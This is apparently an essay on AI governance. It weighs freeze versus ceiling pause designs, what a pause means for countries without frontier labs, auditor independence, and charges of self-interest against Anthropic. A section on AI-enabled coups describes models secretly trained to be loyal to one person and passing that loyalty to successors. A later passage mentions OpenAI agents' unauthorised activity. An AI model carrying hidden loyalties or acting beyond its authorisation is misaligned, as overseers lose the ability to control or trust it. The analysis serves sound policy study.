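Some people may be left behind because they cannot match the advanced AI that others hold. A company or government with much better systems than anyone else could outbid, deceive or threaten the rest, even if the systems did exactly what it asked. Some companies and countries will already be ahead when a pause begins, and the terms of the pause will largely determine whether they stay ahead.

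### A freeze or a common ceiling

Suppose three companies have models that score 100, 85 and 70 on a capability scale, and each gains five points a month. The table shows their scores after a year under different rules.

| Rule | Leader | Rival | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 160 | 145 | 130 |
| No pause, and the leader's models double its speed | 220 | 145 | 130 |
| Everyone stops training at once | 100 | 85 | 70 |
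| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If everyone stops at once, the leader keeps its advantage for as long as the pause lasts, and newcomers cannot win over its customers with a better model. Under a common ceiling, the rival catches up in three months and the newcomer in six. Either rule would prevent the leader from pulling away as it does in the second row. But a ceiling leaves regulators with three companies to watch at the most dangerous permitted level instead of one.

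Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also hold back the leading company. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so the leader could lose much of its advantage by waiting.

Other rules favour large companies because compliance has fixed costs. If the paperwork and testing cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10 per cent for one that takes in $500 million. Exempting small companies helps, but a company that grows past the threshold has to meet the whole cost at once.

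Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to offer limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The limits matter because competitors who meet to discuss the speed of research could easily discuss prices too. Having a public authority set the pace would be safer.

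A slowdown that covered only public releases could widen the gap between AI companies and everyone else. *America First* speculates that coordination between American laboratories might slow the frontier and still preserve their lead, partly because a company can release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their development.

### Countries without frontier laboratories

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a discouraging precedent for countries that are behind when a technology is restricted. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, while the others that joined promised never to acquire any. In return, the five promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

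MIRI's draft AI treaty could divide countries in a similar way. People could keep using existing models, some of which probably took a thousand times as much compute to train as the draft would allow for a new one. American and Chinese companies would keep those models, while a laboratory in Brazil or Nigeria could not legally train a comparable one until the treaty ended. People in those countries could rent access, but the companies could raise the price or cut them off. Open models they had already downloaded would be safer to rely on. If governments banned new open releases to prevent misuse, countries without laboratories would lose much of that independence.

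Most of these countries would not catch up without a pause either, and a pause might give them time to negotiate. They have more influence while the leaders still need something from them. The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea have no company at the frontier, but they supply essential machines, parts or chips, so a halt to chip production would need their help. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer.

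The first talks on rapid AI progress may leave out most countries. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the same problems. A country with neither a frontier laboratory nor an AI institute would probably receive the rules after others had written them.

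The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, has already called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation has some basis, since Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape its rules. A democracy such as India might have a say in those rules but still depend on American companies for the best models.

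### When rulers need fewer people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but many hesitated or moved slowly, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited that vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

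Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove this protection. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state or company could replace staff who might refuse an order with AI systems that obey only that person.
- Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. An army or government might then adopt it without knowing, and the model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped to build.
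- A small group could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. The true numbers would differ because real people influence each other and a plot can survive some refusals, but replacing most of the participants would still make a plot much easier to keep secret.

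Slower progress helps with the first danger if it begins before AI can replace soldiers and senior officials. It does little to prevent uses that existing models can handle, such as searching millions of private messages for signs of dissent. More time would also help researchers learn to find secret loyalties in models. But if a disloyal model is already in use, a pause gives more organisations time to adopt it.

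How a pause affects exclusive access to powerful AI depends on who has to stop and at what level of capability. A common ceiling lets other developers catch up with the leader, while freezing everyone at their current level prolongs the leader's advantage. A pause that exempts military projects could create a much larger advantage. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share powerful capabilities with several groups that can check each other, which conflicts with the usual safety advice to let as few people as possible use a dangerous model. One compromise would be to keep the weights secure but give courts, legislators and independent auditors access to models good enough to check what a government or company was doing with its own models.

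If a few people already control AI that nobody else can challenge, slowing down may only prolong their rule. A pause protects citizens best when they can still vote out, sue or refuse to obey the people who enforce it.

### Controlling the people who enforce a pause

Officials enforcing a pause would need to know who owned large numbers of chips and what those chips were computing. Under MIRI's draft, they would also interview researchers and ban some research. Governments have used such powers before. In March 1979 the US government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had relied on public sources. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A ban on AI research would affect far more people, and a government could abuse it to silence critics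 or help a favoured company.

Measures that make a pause easier to verify can also help a leader seize power. The licensed data centres in Plan A, the proposed American–Chinese agreement, would make secret training harder, but they would also mean that a president who wanted control of the country's AI had fewer sites to take over.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei devotes pages of his November essay to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei had discussed the danger of powerful governments in June. Ojha explains in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that his suggestions included limits on domestic autonomous weapons, stronger privacy laws and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state. Those measures would limit how governments use AI, but Le Pogam is right that a regulator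 who can block a training run also needs limits.

A pause law could expire unless the legislature voted to extend it. Leaving renewal to the executive is a much weaker safeguard, because presidents can keep extending emergency measures. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Companies should also be able to appeal quickly to a court, and the rules should cover the government's own AI projects. Some military details would have to stay secret, but legislators can refuse to fund a project if its managers won't say who has the authority to stop it.

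### Who has the authority to stop

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), the independent researcher Rikard Rosenbacke and three colleagues argue that nobody can now stop frontier AI. Companies can slow their own work but not their competitors'. Outside evaluators can warn but not halt anything, governments have authority only within their borders, and investors have put their money into rapid development.

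This is true of the frontier as a whole but less true of individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their own training, and Congress could pass a law binding every American developer. Outsiders still can't easily tell who inside a company decided to stop training, or whether anyone could have made that decision against the chief executive's wishes.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies, investors, governments and users of AI to answer three questions in public:

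1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is responsible for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside it checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Each answer should include a person's name, the date the arrangement began and a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. It should also say whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop, and a truthful "We have not yet stopped anything" would be acceptable.

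For the third question, companies would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and one team reviews them in turn, taking five months for each. The team would finish reviewing the third model seven months after it was ready and three months after the fourth was ready. By then, the company may have repeated a mistake that the reviewers have only just found. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July.

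A company could publish all this without slowing down or revealing how its models work. That makes the proposal easy to accept but limits what it can achieve, because a company could truthfully report that its chief executive decides everything and nobody else can object. The next step would be a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to stop certain work. A law would have to follow, because a company could withdraw from the contract when it mattered most.

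The paper illustrates its principles with 50 older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervisors. It presents them as analogies, not as proof that the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

### Charges of self-interest

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that David Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks compares testing before release to waiting at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, and predicts that the wait would let China win.

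In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively than let companies shape the rules.

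Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. thezvi thinks this is only sometimes true. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had promised only to let others watch it, not to slow down alone. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks partly answers that criticism. The company also says it has moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

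Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the proposed speed limit, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One day's share price is weak evidence of a motive, but it suggests that investors did not expect the measures to cost Anthropic much.

A proposal's details show more clearly whom it would help. Amodei's support for export controls would hurt Chinese competitors, and requiring outside evaluators would be easier for Anthropic, which already has them, than for a company that has none. But the legal waiting period he proposed after Karpf wrote would restrain Anthropic whenever it was ahead. He also opposes two things that a company looking mainly for protection would probably ask for: a federal law that would broadly prevent states from setting stricter rules, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply.

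The critics have interests too, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and Le Pogam runs a start-up. After OpenAI published its own plan for governing frontier AI, most commentators asked why it had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what would make the plan work and finds that its requirements depend on earlier steps that OpenAI had not spelled out. That is a more useful way to judge a company's proposal, because its motives don't show whether the proposal is good.

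### Comparing the checks on offer

Outside evaluators, auditors and inspectors differ most in who chooses them and what they can stop.

| Check | Who chooses the checkers | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Nothing |
| Licensed auditors | A rating and assignment system, under Anthropic's June framework | Nothing directly, but a regulator could act on their findings |
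| White House accord | The company | Nothing, though the company itself could act |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | An independent body | Listed training runs, releases and uses of agents, while the contract lasts |
| International inspectors | Member governments | Nothing unless governments act |

Evaluators embedded at Anthropic are allowed to publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Infobae reports that the company can remove sensitive information but has promised not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, he expects many to apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid the firm $52 million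 in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's earlier risk reports shows that an evaluator can disagree with the company that gives it access. But METR depends on Anthropic for that access, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from its November review. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model, can order a bank to change and do not lose their jobs if the bank objects.

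Licensed auditors could be more independent if companies did not choose them. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and The Decoder reports that the rating and assignment system is meant to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), compared pollution auditors whom factories had hired with auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI auditors would have a harder job because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe.

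Auditors also need clear standards. thezvi worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but hides what matters, and says Anthropic already keeps a safety framework for California's law separate from the policy it actually follows.

The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers: technical controls on a model, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Companies are to watch for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and to make sure their models do not break into other systems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. So each company could hire a different auditor to apply different tests. The accord is also voluntary, as Mascellino notes, so a company that ignored it would face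 embarrassment but no fine. It could still be useful if officials wrote into law the standards that companies are now drafting.

International oversight would give countries without frontier laboratories more of a say. The UN's scientific panel on AI can study incidents and warn governments, but it cannot inspect a company or stop a training run. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect companies, though it would need governments to punish violations. The nuclear agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, may be a more realistic model. Its members agree on common rules, and each country's supervisors enforce them.

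Even a strong supervisor may be reluctant to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never took the most drastic steps before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore require an AI supervisor to record its decisions not to act as well as those to intervene, and someone else to review them.
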